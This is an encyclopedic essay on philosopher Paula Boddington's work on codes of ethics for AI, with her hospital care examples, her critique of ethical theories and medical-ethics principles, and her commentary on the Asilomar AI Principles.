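# Paula Boddington on codes of ethics and the philosophy of AI ethics

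## Boddington's career, her main works and her method

Paula Boddington is a British philosopher who works on the ethics of medicine, genomics and artificial intelligence (AI). She has written two books on AI ethics, the study of how people ought to build and use AI systems. The shorter one, from 2017, examines whether the people who develop AI could have a code of professional ethics, a professional body's statement of how its members must behave towards clients and the public. The longer one, from 2023, is a textbook. She came to AI after years of work on medical research, and her writing on it keeps returning to what changes when a machine takes over something that a person used to do, a question as pressing in hospitals as in computing.

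### Training and posts

Boddington studied philosophy and psychology at Keele University, then took a BPhil and a doctorate in philosophy at Corpus Christi College, Oxford. She also holds a master's degree from Cardiff in the legal aspects of medical practice. By the time Lofthouse (2018) profiled her for Oxford's alumni in *Rage for and against the Machine*, Boddington had held posts at Oxford, Bristol, Cardiff and the Australian National University. Two jobs outside philosophy also influenced her. As a laboratory technician at a photographic company, she punched data into cards for computers the size of fridge freezers. She held the lowest rank as a nursing auxiliary on a long-stay neurological ward in London, and learned there who gets listened to in a hospital.

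Her research before AI dealt largely with genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA, and led to *Ethical Challenges in Genomics Research* (2012). She then became a Senior Researcher in Oxford's Department of Computer Science, a post tied to a single project on codes of ethics for AI, according to the biography in Five Books' *Books by Paula Boddington*. Afterwards she joined the philosophy faculty of the New College of the Humanities, now Northeastern University London, and worked with a Cardiff University team on the hospital care of people with dementia. Northeastern University London's *The Hospital Care of People with Dementia* (2022) records a talk she gave on that research with Katie Featherstone of Cardiff in November 2020. She is now Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare at the University of West London, where she continues the dementia research.

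### The Oxford project

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The money came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker. The recommended award for the Oxford project was $125,000, less than two per cent of the total (Future of Life Institute, 2023, *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research*). Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department, led the project, and the other members of the team were Boddington and Peter Millican, a philosopher at Hertford College.

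The project summary promised to start developing a code. It named medicine, autonomous vehicles and automated trading as test areas, and it also looked ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Within a year the aim had narrowed. Boddington (2016), in *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, told a workshop in New York that the purpose was to clarify what such codes are for and why they are hard to write, and that the team would not produce one. Later events rather supported this decision, as codes were plentiful by 2020. Writing in The Philosophers' Magazine that year, she put the number of guidelines and regulations on AI ethics worldwide at 53 when she last looked.

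The project's main product was Boddington's book. The team also organised the New York workshop and another in Oxford, both in 2016, and edited a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines*. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge*, described plans for the issue to cover the law on autonomous vehicles, the ethics of automated trading and superintelligence. According to the University of Oxford's *Events and News*, it consists of an editorial and four papers. Boddington also joined the ethics initiative of the engineering body IEEE. The project had no representative at the January 2017 meeting that drew up the Asilomar AI Principles.

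### The two books

In *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, Boddington (2017) asks how anyone could write a workable code for a field that moves so quickly. The 124-page book begins by explaining what ethics is, then discusses professional codes and how AI challenges them, and ends with practical suggestions. One of its central claims is that developments in AI require people to reconsider some fundamental questions in ethics.

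Wooldridge and Millican each wrote a foreword. Millican admired her refusal to promote any one theory and her readiness to expose "pompous vacuities" in public statements about ethics, and warned readers not to expect easy answers. Both men were her colleagues on the grant, so their praise counts for less than a stranger's would. Lofthouse, who had no such tie to the project, doubted that a two-page section could settle whether moral progress exists. Boddington replied that she wanted to open up a conversation, not provide answers. That is a fair description of the book, which does not contain a draft code.

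Boddington's *AI Ethics* (2023) is four times as long, at 522 pages. It grew out of her teaching on a master's course, as she explains in Warburton's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence Books*, a pair of interviews from 2017 and 2023. She had computing and engineering students in mind but tried to write for anyone. The eleven chapters begin with the history of AI ethics, the philosophy of technology and the methods of applied ethics, then take up human nature and the value of intelligence. She reaches the standard ethical theories only in the sixth chapter. The next chapters cover the foundations of ethics and what makes someone a person, and the last three deal with online communication, work and superintelligence, and moral machines. The book includes exercises and case studies throughout, and each chapter ends with notes for teachers.

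In *Paula Boddington, AI ethics*, a review for the journal *Argument*, the Polish philosopher Andrzej Dąbrowski (2023) calls the textbook impressive and erudite. He says it covers most of the field's important problems clearly and as a connected whole, though he notes that several rival volumes already existed. His criticisms mostly concern the seventh chapter, where Boddington insists that questions about the nature of moral judgement underlie every verdict on AI but doesn't discuss ethical intuitionism, the view that people know right from wrong by intuition first. Dąbrowski wants to know whether intuition reduces to emotion and whether a machine could have either. He would also have liked a full treatment of the different kinds of artificial moral agent, from devices that merely affect human lives to machines that would reason about ethics as people do. He offers these criticisms as advice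 for a second edition and doesn't consider the faults serious.

### Ethics in context

The subtitle of Boddington's genomics book, *a guide to understanding ethics in context*, describes the method she brought to AI. She judges an ethical question within the institutions, history and working practices in which it arises. *Is AI Ethics Special?*, a short University of Oxford essay on the project's website, advises readers to "look closely at the world".

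Data sharing illustrates Boddington's method. In genomics, requiring scientists to share their data can disadvantage researchers who lack the means to share data in return, even though the policy looks plainly good when considered alone. In a 2016 workshop paper, Boddington finds the same pattern in AI. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines refuses military money, and collaborates with civilian researchers only if no more than 15 per cent of their funding over the previous five years came from military sources. The rule is easy to understand as a statement of principle, but it also shuts out people who cannot find other funds. Boddington's point holds whether or not one shares the institute's politics.

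A second example in the same paper shows how a new technique can change the way people define the problem it is meant to solve. When the British fertility regulator approved mitochondrial transfer, a treatment that lets women avoid passing on certain inherited diseases, it praised the technique for giving them the chance of a healthy child. Boddington observes that these women could already carry a child from a donated egg. The praise made sense only if a child of one's own must have one's own nuclear DNA, an assumption nobody had argued for. She expects the same with AI, where an available tool can determine what people take the problem to be without their noticing.

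Boddington also drew on her experience of genomics to sort AI's problems. Some were familiar from that field, including unpredictable development, masses of personal data and responsibility spread across large networks of researchers. She considers the use of AI to enhance, supplement or replace human work and judgement characteristic of the technology, though not necessarily unique to it. She thinks rules are harder to transfer between fields than lessons. In *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, she recalls how regulators forced social science into a model meant for medical research and hampered valid studies. The same caution applies to copying medical ethics into AI.

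### Robots on the ward

Her most developed example comes from hospitals and contrasts robots that look alike to a regulator. A report for the European Parliament had urged the European Union to consider surgical robots, which stay under the control of the surgeon or surgical team. Boddington agrees that they deserve attention but sees little new in them, because medicine already regulates its devices and the training of its surgeons, patient groups also keep watch, and the robots make no decisions of their own. She finds no reason in the report to think these arrangements inadequate.

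Using a robot for routine care, such as feeding patients or taking them to the toilet, seems humbler than using one for surgery but raises more ethical questions. Boddington examined the toileting case in *Robots doing our dirty work*, a paper for a Delft conference in December 2016, which the University of Oxford (2016) put online. She begins with her own time as an auxiliary. A patient she calls Anna was taking drugs for tuberculosis and constantly complained of nausea. The nurses thought she was exaggerating, and more than one of them remarked on her past abortions, which had no evident bearing on her treatment. Boddington had once taken the same kind of medication and knew how sick it made people, but she had too little standing for anyone to act on what she knew, and Anna waited longer for relief.

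The robot may therefore lower the status of the remaining care workers still further. Research on nursing suggested that as nurses took on technical tasks and left basic care to assistants, prestige went with the technical work. Knowledge about patients is also at risk, since a robot's records may look more objective than an assistant's remarks, while what an assistant learns at the bedside never enters the system. Finally, the robot may reduce human contact. Small talk during washing or toileting is not an official duty, but in Boddington's account it helps present a patient to the rest of the ward as a particular person with a claim on everyone's sympathy.

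She does not rule out using the robots in hospitals. Nurses who cannot give good care become distressed and withdraw from their patients, and a machine that eased the workload might reverse this. She told Lofthouse that some patients enter hospital continent and leave incontinent, and that a "carebot" which helped someone to the toilet safely could be less embarrassing than calling a nurse who is already under pressure. The Delft paper was speculative, and she said at the start that it would contain no answers because they had to wait for empirical research.

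Some of that research now exists. Boddington wrote the Delft paper while preparing a study of continence care with a group of ethnographers, researchers who spend long periods inside a setting to understand how its members see it. Boddington (2025), in *Dementia care*, draws on more than 500 days of the team's observation, over eight years, in hospitals across England and Wales. The team saw one pattern so often that it acquired a name. A patient with dementia tries to get up to use the toilet, and a nurse says there is no need because the patient is wearing a pad. When the patient tries again, staff take this as a sign of confusion and raise the bedrails. The patient, still wanting the toilet, becomes a "climber" who risks a worse fall. The observers found no malpractice. Staff had to record falls and keep to a timetable, but they did not have to record conversations with patients.

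This bears on the common promise that AI will free nursing staff for more human work. During a quiet spell on one ward, a healthcare assistant set up a horse race on a games console for three men with dementia. Senior nurses reprimanded the assistant, and a doctor then insisted that the patients go back to bed. The assistant had time to spare, but the ward did not regard this as a proper use of it. Boddington infers that staff will spend the time a machine saves with patients only where a hospital already counts talking to them as part of the job. The evidence for the ward culture is strong, but the effect of a care robot is an inference from it, since the team studied existing care and did not test a robot. A hospital that introduced robots might also change its timetable.

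Boddington's case study *Robot camel jockeys*, from the University of Oxford, also considers people who are easily overlooked. In Gulf camel racing, small robots replaced child jockeys, many of whom had been trafficked, and the technology press celebrated the change. One human rights organisation reported that about 3,000 of the children were missing, while UNICEF in Dubai said that the vast majority of those in the United Arab Emirates had gone home. The reports conflict too much to establish what happened to the children, and Boddington concludes that we should look very closely at what happens to the people a machine displaces.

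### Her quarrel with the three theories

Courses in applied ethics commonly begin with three families of theory. Consequentialism holds that the right action is the one with the best consequences; utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures these in happiness. Deontology holds that an action is right when it follows a principle or set of principles, such as a rule against lying. Virtue ethics holds that the right action is what a fully virtuous person would do.

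In her 2020 article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Boddington calls it a "catastrophically appalling strategy" to set out consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics and proceed from there, and says that for AI it is hopeless. Her target is the simplistic use of these theories, which she thinks is the usual one. Her main reason is that consequentialists care that the best outcome occurs, not who or what brings it about. She argues that consequentialism therefore can't help with one of the main questions about AI, which is whether it matters that a human or a machine does something. She had addressed virtue ethics in the 2016 workshop paper, arguing that Aristotle's version assumes a stable society in which the young learn practical wisdom from their elders, whereas nobody's elders have lived with the technologies in question. Neither piece contains a comparable argument against deontology,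 so her reasons don't fully support dismissing all three.

A consequentialist has a good reply, which is that who acts matters only to the extent that it changes how things turn out. Boddington's own hospital examples include many such changes, such as the assistant who no longer learns that a patient feels sick and the patient who eats every meal alone. A consequentialist also need not count only pleasure. If human company, or the exercise of one's own judgement, is good in itself, then a hospital that loses these is worse for it even if every meal arrives on time. On this view, most of her case against a badly introduced care robot is already consequentialist. If a machine's results are as good as a person's even when these goods are counted, the consequentialist says that it does not matter which of them does the work. Boddington may well think that answer wrong.

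Her other objection is harder to meet. The reply depends on knowing whether people are better off, but AI may change how they form their desires and what they notice they are missing. She told Warburton in 2017 that adding up harms and benefits is attractive when a technology is new and poorly understood, but asked how anyone could count them if AI is changing how people think about themselves and each other. Patients who had only ever known robot carers might report perfect satisfaction. A consequentialist who wants to say that they have still lost something must defend a view of what a good human life contains, and cannot get that view from calculating outcomes. Boddington accepts that one can keep much of consequentialism if one seriously supplements it, and this is the kind of supplement she has in mind.

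## Why professions have codes of ethics, and how AI departs from the pattern

Boddington's argument for codes of professional ethics concerns people whose training and position give them power over others. She lacked that power as a nursing auxiliary, when she knew why a patient felt sick but didn't have the standing to make anyone act on it. *Codes of Professional Ethics*, the fourth chapter of her first AI book (Boddington, 2017), explains what established professions put in their codes and why. The next chapter argues that AI fits this pattern badly.

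### What a code is for

A surgeon's patient usually cannot judge whether an operation is necessary or was done well, and so has to trust someone who may be mistaken, careless or greedy. Boddington finds the same gradient of vulnerability in every profession, with professionals having more knowledge and power than the people who depend on their work. Clients often know something the professional needs to know, such as how a pain feels, but this doesn't close the gap. Accreditation widens the gap by giving prestige to accredited practitioners and excluding others, however skilled.

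Each of the usual duties in a code addresses part of this vulnerability. Patients can't check a surgeon's skill, so the surgeon promises to be competent, keep up to date and refuse work outside that competence. Patients also can't see the risks for themselves, so the surgeon must disclose them. Honesty also means being able to explain what one did and why. A code usually protects outsiders too because, as the University of Oxford project page notes, drugs can kill as well as cure, and bridges can collapse. Professionals must benefit their clients, but they generally need only avoid harming the public.

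Professional bodies can discipline or expel members who break the code. Expulsion ends a career in some professions, and the law may punish the worst cases. Boddington gives as much attention to what she calls soft power, the respect that a professional body and its code command. Professionals have income and social standing to lose, and years inside an institution have taught them its expectations. She doesn't think this guarantees good conduct, and notes that whistleblowers often fear retaliation and sometimes suffer it. Outside pressure can help. After drug companies suppressed unfavourable results, medical journals refused to publish clinical trials that sponsors had not publicly registered before they began.

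### What codes take for granted

Professional codes of ethics depend on conditions that they seldom state. Members of the profession must understand their work well enough to control its results, and the field must change slowly enough for their understanding to keep up. People must be able to tell who belongs to the profession and which body speaks for it. They must also regard the profession's service as good, at least when professionals provide it properly.

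Surgery meets these conditions fairly well. Techniques change, but a surgeon who trained twenty years ago can learn the new ones. Hospitals can find out who has a licence, and almost everyone agrees that health is worth having.

Even here there is less agreement than there seems to be. Boddington points out that nobody has found an uncontroversial definition of health. She quotes one from Aboriginal Australia, published in 1989, that includes dignity, justice and people's control over their physical environment. She argues that it is so broad because colonisation had overturned a whole way of life, and a narrower definition would have missed most of the damage. She wonders whether AI might bring changes that people can only judge in similarly broad terms. Medicine manages without a settled definition because the practice is old and the disputes mostly concern hard cases, but AI has no such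 practice to rely on.

### Where AI breaks the pattern

The surgeon can be compared with a developer who trains a machine-learning system to decide which patients on a hospital's waiting list the surgeon will see first. The system learns from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. This example illustrates the differences Boddington describes, though it is not hers.

People can develop AI entirely outside professional accreditation, as Boddington (2017) observes in *Does AI Raise Any Distinctive Ethical Questions?*, the third chapter of the same book. In the fifth chapter she imagines one such developer working in their mother's basement, who might be an evil maniac or, possibly worse, a reckless well-wisher. She welcomed the ethics work of IEEE, which had more than 400,000 members when she wrote, but nobody had to join it to build an AI system. She calls the field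 a "Wild West" in which nobody is sure who should be sheriff. The field also lacks the procedure a professional body has for establishing what its members agree on.

AI also lacks an agreed purpose. Some people in the field fear superintelligence, while others work eagerly to bring it about. AI has such varied uses that the developer of the waiting-list system might next work on political advertising, where a commitment to health offers no guidance. Boddington concludes that a general code for AI would have to be very broad, and that each area would need its own, more detailed code.

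The worry about unaccredited developers applies less to some kinds of AI. Boddington accepts that autonomous vehicles, for example, need a large and expensive laboratory, and a code could apply to the people who work in one through their employer. But the employer may be more powerful than any body that might enforce the code.

### More power, less control

Boddington describes two changes that pull in opposite directions. One is that some firms are gaining power over everyone else. They have the money and computing capacity to develop AI, they hold personal data, and they influence what people read. A surgeon also has great power, but only over the patient and only for a time. Boddington cites a letter of March 2017 in which Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, warned about using personal data to target political advertising. Three years later, in an article for The Philosophers'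 Magazine, she described writing in lockdown, when almost everything she could learn about the world beyond her window came through software that very few people controlled. She says anyone who fears that a superintelligence will one day take control is "worrying in the wrong place", because people have already lost so much control.

Meanwhile, the makers of AI are losing control of what they make. A machine-learning system can be a "black box", whose creators know little or nothing about how it reaches its results. The developer of the waiting-list system may know how often it agrees with experienced doctors but not why it placed one patient below another. Boddington connects this with the control problem, the difficulty of keeping a capable AI system doing what its makers and users intend. She cites Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't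 control it. The story implies that a fully trained sorcerer would have managed better, and she suspects this is too optimistic for some forms of AI.

The loss of control does not offset the growth of power. The public depends more heavily on AI firms, and the people who would owe it protection are less able to provide it. For example, a surgeon can fulfill the duty to disclose risks by telling a patient about the known complications of an operation. An AI developer can't disclose a fault that nobody has found, and can only be candid about how much remains unknown.

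Boddington infers that outsiders need a larger say in codes for AI than in those of other professions. This addresses the growth of power well, since the public can object to a firm's aims without knowing how its systems work. It does less to address the makers' ignorance. A patients' group could insist that the waiting-list system give priority to people in pain, but it couldn't tell whether the system was doing so for the right reasons. Finding out would take technical work or long observation of the results.

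### Rules for the machine

Professional codes usually cover how professionals behave and how their services affect other people. Boddington argues that a code for AI needs a third layer, covering how the machines behave. A surgeon controls the scalpel directly, so rules for the surgeon are enough. But an AI system that ranks patients on a waiting list ranks people its developer has never heard of, by a method the developer didn't specify. Even an honest and competent developer would still have to decide whether the system should give reasons, when it should defer to a doctor, and which comparisons, if any, it should refuse to make.

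Boddington's point requires only that the machine does things its makers did not individually choose, not that it is a moral agent. She adds that anyone who tries to build ethical behaviour into a machine must think about choice, responsibility and the nature of ethics, and she considers this too important to leave to AI professionals.

Developers now publish documents of roughly this kind. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI has its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Boddington's book predates both, so the comparison is not hers, but the documents bear out her prediction that the behaviour of machines would need its own rules.

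Published rules for AI systems, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, don't supply the authority that Boddington thought a code needed. A surgeon answers to a body that isn't their employer and can end their career, whereas OpenAI itself wrote the Model Spec, trains its models to follow it and sells access to them. AI has also almost reversed the usual order, since the leading systems have detailed published rules while the people who build them mostly work without a licence.

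### Is AI ethics a special case?

Boddington accepts that AI shares many of its ethical problems with genomics. In her third chapter, she says she thinks AI's characteristic feature is that it enhances or replaces human judgement. Helping people to reason would not be enough, since an abacus does that. A machine that acts on its own does not always reduce human control. An autonomous missile can pursue a more precise goal than a bullet, which nobody can steer after it is fired.

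Replacing human judgement matters to ethics because any account of right and wrong needs an account of agents, their powers and their limits. People praise or blame someone for an act only if that person could have judged and acted differently. A technology that changes who judges therefore affects the subject matter of ethical theories, as well as giving them new cases.

The argument is persuasive but too broad, because institutions replaced individual judgement long before AI. A hospital could rank its waiting list with a points system printed on a card, and the surgeon would have no more say than under the developer's software. But someone wrote the card, and a patient who thought it unfair could read it and object to a particular line. With machine learning, there may be nobody who wrote the rule or can state it. Boddington's case is strongest where AI replaces individual judgement and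 the basis for its decisions is hidden.

AI also differs in its reach. Wolpe, in *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*, remarks that bioethics tends to deal with episodes. Most people face decisions about surgery or organ donation only at particular moments, and medicine is only one part of their lives. Boddington makes the related point that AI reaches into so many activities that no single professional value can cover it.

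### Medicine as a model

In its grant summary, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Oxford project cited the medical sciences as an example of a field where codes of ethics are embedded in the research culture, and proposed to extend the lessons to AI. Others have gone further and adopted the actual principles of medical ethics for AI.

The best-known attempt is *AI4People* (2018), by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. They compared 47 principles from six sets of AI principles with the four that bioethicists commonly use: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (letting people decide for themselves) and justice. They found that the four "adapt surprisingly well" to AI, but added a fifth, explicability, which requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for the way it works.

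In The Philosophers' Magazine, Boddington scathingly compares this kind of borrowing to using tired old frameworks "left in the back of the van" and adding upgrades as needed. She also criticises the claim in *AI4People* that AI lets people do "more, better, and faster", since it is debatable whether doing more, or doing it faster, improves many human activities. Her main example is autonomy. Doctors respect it by asking competent patients for consent, but AI may alter the capacity that consent depends on, by changing what people notice and how far they can explain their own decisions. A principle of respect for autonomy gives developers no guidance on how to handle such changes.

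Floridi and colleagues observe that a patient loses autonomy involuntarily, through illness, whereas people hand decisions to AI willingly. They propose that people should always keep the power to take a decision back. They also ask whether humanity is the patient receiving AI or the doctor prescribing it, and answer that this depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity designs the technology for nearly everyone else. Boddington has a similar worry about power, and she differs from them more over how much philosophical work remains once one has a list of principles.

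Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why the list could fail even if every item on it were right. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles or values for AI. Mittelstadt, who cites Boddington's book, argues that principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

- a common aim, together with a legal duty to act in the interests of the people served;
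- a long professional history that has produced norms of good practice;
- proven methods for turning principles into everyday decisions;
- strong legal and professional means of holding people to account.

A surgeon's main obligation is to the patient, while an AI developer works for a company whose principal duty is to its shareholders. A surgeon who is unsure what a principle such as fairness requires can turn to precedents, ethics committees and colleagues who have faced the question before. The developer has to choose among rival meanings of "fair", and agreement on the principle hides disagreement about what it means. A negligent surgeon can lose the right to practise, but professional bodies in computing can only expel a member, who in most countries can carry on working. Mittelstadt proposes licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps beginning with public-sector uses such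 as police facial recognition.

The first of these differences exposes a difficulty for Boddington's account of codes. The developer's client is the hospital, while the patients on the waiting list are members of the public. An ordinary code would therefore require the developer to benefit the hospital but only to avoid harming the patients, who have much more to lose. A code for AI that kept this distinction between clients and the public would give weaker protection to the people most at risk.

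The surgeon may also be the wrong person to compare with the developer. Someone who designs a scanner or develops a drug doesn't meet patients either, and patients rely more on regulators who test the product than on the designer's code of ethics. Mittelstadt partly answers this by arguing that strict regulation in medicine keeps profit from overriding patients' interests, and that AI had no unified framework of this kind in 2019. But his argument supports regulating products more than it supports a professional code. Boddington's own treatment of surgical robots also favors regulation, since she was content to leave them to the existing checks on medical devices and surgical training.

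Boddington returned to the subject in 2026 with a chapter in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, "What Can AI Ethics Learn from Medical Ethics, Bioethics, and Animal Ethics?". The volume's editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, summarise her view: older fields offer useful resources and also help to show why AI's questions are particularly hard. Brendan Shea (2026), reviewing the volume for *Philosophy in Review*, reports that she names three sources of this difficulty: the huge scale of AI, the lack of professional and legal practices, and the effects on our own agency. All three were already in her 2017 book.

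The philosopher Thomas Grote, whose chapter accompanies hers, is more sceptical. In Shea's summary, Grote considers the principles approach largely useless for AI because medicine and AI deal with different types of problem. Shea finds this plausible but would have liked Grote to engage more with work such as Floridi's. Boddington's position is easier to defend, because AI developers can learn from medicine what a working system of accountability looks like even if the four principles of medical ethics solve none of their problems.

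### Can anyone explain what the machine did?

Boddington contrasts AI with medicine on explicability, the fifth principle, which Floridi and colleagues added. Doctors often don't fully understand how a treatment works, she says, but medicine has robust safeguards for this and its knowledge steadily grows. AI, however, might make decisions "that we cannot even in principle explain". If she is right, developers of some systems could never satisfy the principle. She acknowledged that experts disagreed about how far machine decisions could be made explainable.

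The claim is too strong, because a computer can record every calculation that the waiting-list system performs. In one sense, then, a complete account of each decision is always available, but it would run to millions or billions of steps and a patient would learn nothing from it. Boddington makes the point more accurately in her 2020 article when she says that even if we could write out everything the AI did, the result might be too complicated to help us understand. The obstacle is then how much a person can take in, and a good summary might overcome it.

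Research on such summaries has had mixed results. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, can trace parts of the process that produces a model's output, but they have no complete account of how a large model works. This supports Boddington's pessimism about what developers can explain in practice, though she doesn't make the connection herself. It doesn't show that explanation is impossible in principle, and the partial successes are some evidence against that.

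A hospital might be able to justify using the system without knowing how it works. It could point to good results over thousands of cases, much as a doctor can defend a drug whose action nobody fully understands. But those results wouldn't explain why the patient at the bottom of the list has to wait. If a surgeon had ranked her, the explanation might be poor or even mistaken, but she could dispute it and the surgeon could reconsider. Boddington regards this exchange as part of ethics itself, which in her view requires people to explain themselves to others and listen to the response.

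## How codes of ethics fail, and what Boddington recommends

In her chapter on professional codes, Boddington asks whether codes of ethics can make a situation worse, and answers "Yes" in the heading. She thinks a code can make developers less aware that they may have to answer for their systems, when it ought to remind them. For example, if a patient objects to her place on a hospital waiting list, the developers of the ranking system may be the people who owe her an answer.

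### How a code can do harm

Once an organisation has a code, its staff may decide that ethics is someone else's job. Boddington is wary of titles such as Chief Values Officer for this reason, although she accepts that naming a responsible person can stop responsibility from getting lost in a large team. One group might collect the records for the waiting-list system, another train it and a third sell it to hospitals, and each could assume that the ethics officer had thought about the patients. The officer would probably know less than any of them about what the system could do. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre that also draws on Boddington, cites a similar argument by the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who holds that only scientists can fully appreciate the potential implications of their work.

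People who do read the code may follow only its letter. Medical researchers have shopped around for a lenient ethics board, or run their trials in countries with looser standards. Boddington also mentions hospital staff whose task is "consenting the patient", as if consent were a procedure that one person performs on another. To discourage this attitude, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, replaced the phrase "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" when it revised its code. According to its magazine, Communications of the ACM, members should use the principles to guide their deliberations, not follow them unthinkingly. Looser wording makes it harder to comply only on paper, but also harder to show that anyone has broken the code.

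Signing a declaration can take the place of acting on it. Signing is easy and may leave people with an inflated view of their own character. Boddington suggests that ethical regulation can also calm the public's justified fears without changing what caused them. She notes that Britain's Principles of Robotics can be seen as an attempt to avoid the kind of backlash that met genetically modified crops.

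A strict code also binds only the people who accept it. In *Super Duper Jezebel*, a children's book that Boddington cites, the heroine never breaks a rule. She refuses to run from a crocodile in the playground because the school forbids running, and she is the only child it catches. Laboratories that give up a dangerous line of research may likewise lose the ability to counter those who continue it. Rob Reich, writing for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that one company's code has no effect on bad practice elsewhere and so achieves little until the whole industry adopts it. Boddington's warning is sound, but any firm in a race can misuse it as an excuse not to restrain itself.

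Finally, ethical limits can move a little at a time. Thirty years before Boddington's book, the consensus in Britain was that nobody would consider letting parents choose an embryo's sex for social reasons, but people later considered it. She compares this to the story of the frog that stays in slowly heating water, though she admits the story is probably false. She worries that small steps can add up to a change that everyone would have refused if someone had proposed it all at once. She doesn't assume that every such change is bad, because people may have learned that their fears were mistaken.

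### Germany's guidelines of 1931

In 1931 the German Minister of the Interior issued guidelines on new therapies and human experimentation. They distinguished research meant to treat the patient from research with no such aim. Doctors had to give appropriate information, obtain clear consent and keep a written record. The guidelines also assigned responsibilities and prohibited experiments on the dying. Boddington calls the code impressive and historically very early. Within a few years, doctors who knew the code well took part in some of the worst medical atrocities.

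This proves that a good code is not enough, but not that the code did harm, since nothing in the history suggests that the doctors would have behaved better without one. The same is true of Enron, the American energy company, which ignored its inspiring code, according to an essay on the University of Oxford project's website. Boddington concludes that a code is only as good as the institution behind it. The German case warrants a stronger conclusion, because the state itself had turned to persecution and no professional body could have enforced the guidelines against it.

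She draws another lesson from the Nuremberg trials, where "I was only following orders" failed as an excuse. She argues that following instructions is not a morality, even when the instructions are good. A doctor who asks for consent only because a rule requires it has no reason to keep asking if the rule is removed.

### How her psychological evidence has stood up

Boddington supports her account of these dangers with social psychology, some of which has held up better than the rest. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, volunteers believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner, who was really an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest voltage. Boddington takes from Milgram that the shocks increased in small steps, and that volunteers who voiced moral doubts could still think of themselves as good people, which made it easier to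 continue.

Milgram's basic finding has partly held up. Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in 2009, stopping at 150 volts to protect the volunteers, and found them only slightly less willing to continue than Milgram's. Gina Perry and colleagues later reanalysed Milgram's records and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. The claim about voicing doubts is weaker, because it was Milgram's interpretation of what volunteers did. He didn't test it by encouraging some of them to speak up and others to keep quiet.

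Philip Zimbardo's Stanford Prison Experiment has held up less well. Zimbardo randomly assigned students to act as guards or prisoners, and many of the guards became harsh. Boddington uses Zimbardo's work to show how easily responsibility dissolves in a group. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher who studied the archives, reported that the experimenters had coached the guards on how to treat the prisoners. The experiment therefore cannot show that people turn cruel simply because they are given a role. If anything, it illustrates what leaders can get people to do. Boddington also describes how the experiment ended early after Christina Maslach, who was not directly involved, saw what was happening and protested. Boddington can still use that episode to support her case for outside observers, though only as an anecdote.

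Research on meritocracy is more relevant because it varied an organisation's stated values. Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard (2010) asked people with management experience to award bonuses to fictional employees. When the company's stated values emphasised merit, participants gave larger bonuses to men than to women with equally good evaluations. In a later study of a real company, Castilla found that gaps in pay rewards narrowed once managers had to account for their decisions. These studies support Boddington's view that procedures matter more than declarations. She is less careful when she cites Michelle Duguid and Melissa Thomas-Hunt as evidence that training against implicit bias may backfire, since they tested messages about how common stereotyping is, not training courses.

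### A test on software developers

The most direct test of a computing code came a year after the book. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

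Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them taken from questions developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would write the software. The researchers suggest that notorious cases may influence developers more than codes do, but these students may also have differed from the others in other ways.

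The experiment measured what people said they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a modest effect. The control group was also told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a full code with a one-sentence statement. The imaginary company had no ethics committee, no penalties and no colleagues to consult. Boddington would expect a code with so little behind it to have no effect, but the result does not support her stronger claim that codes make conduct worse. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the team's university, that it was still admirable for the ACM to keep a robust code.

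### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on beneficial AI from a conference in California in January 2017. Boddington ends her book with a critical commentary on the principles, although the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, also funded her research.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted a list of principles from existing reports, surveyed the participants and revised it. Small groups then reworked the list at the conference, and a principle stayed only if at least 90 per cent of participants supported it. Boddington objects that the institute did not say how it chose the participants. She estimates from the list of names that about 20 per cent were women. She adds that no procedure ensured that participants represented their own fields, and that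 the five principles on research leave out the public. She would also have liked to know what the participants disagreed about, because a group can reach consensus by choosing words abstract enough to hide its disagreements.

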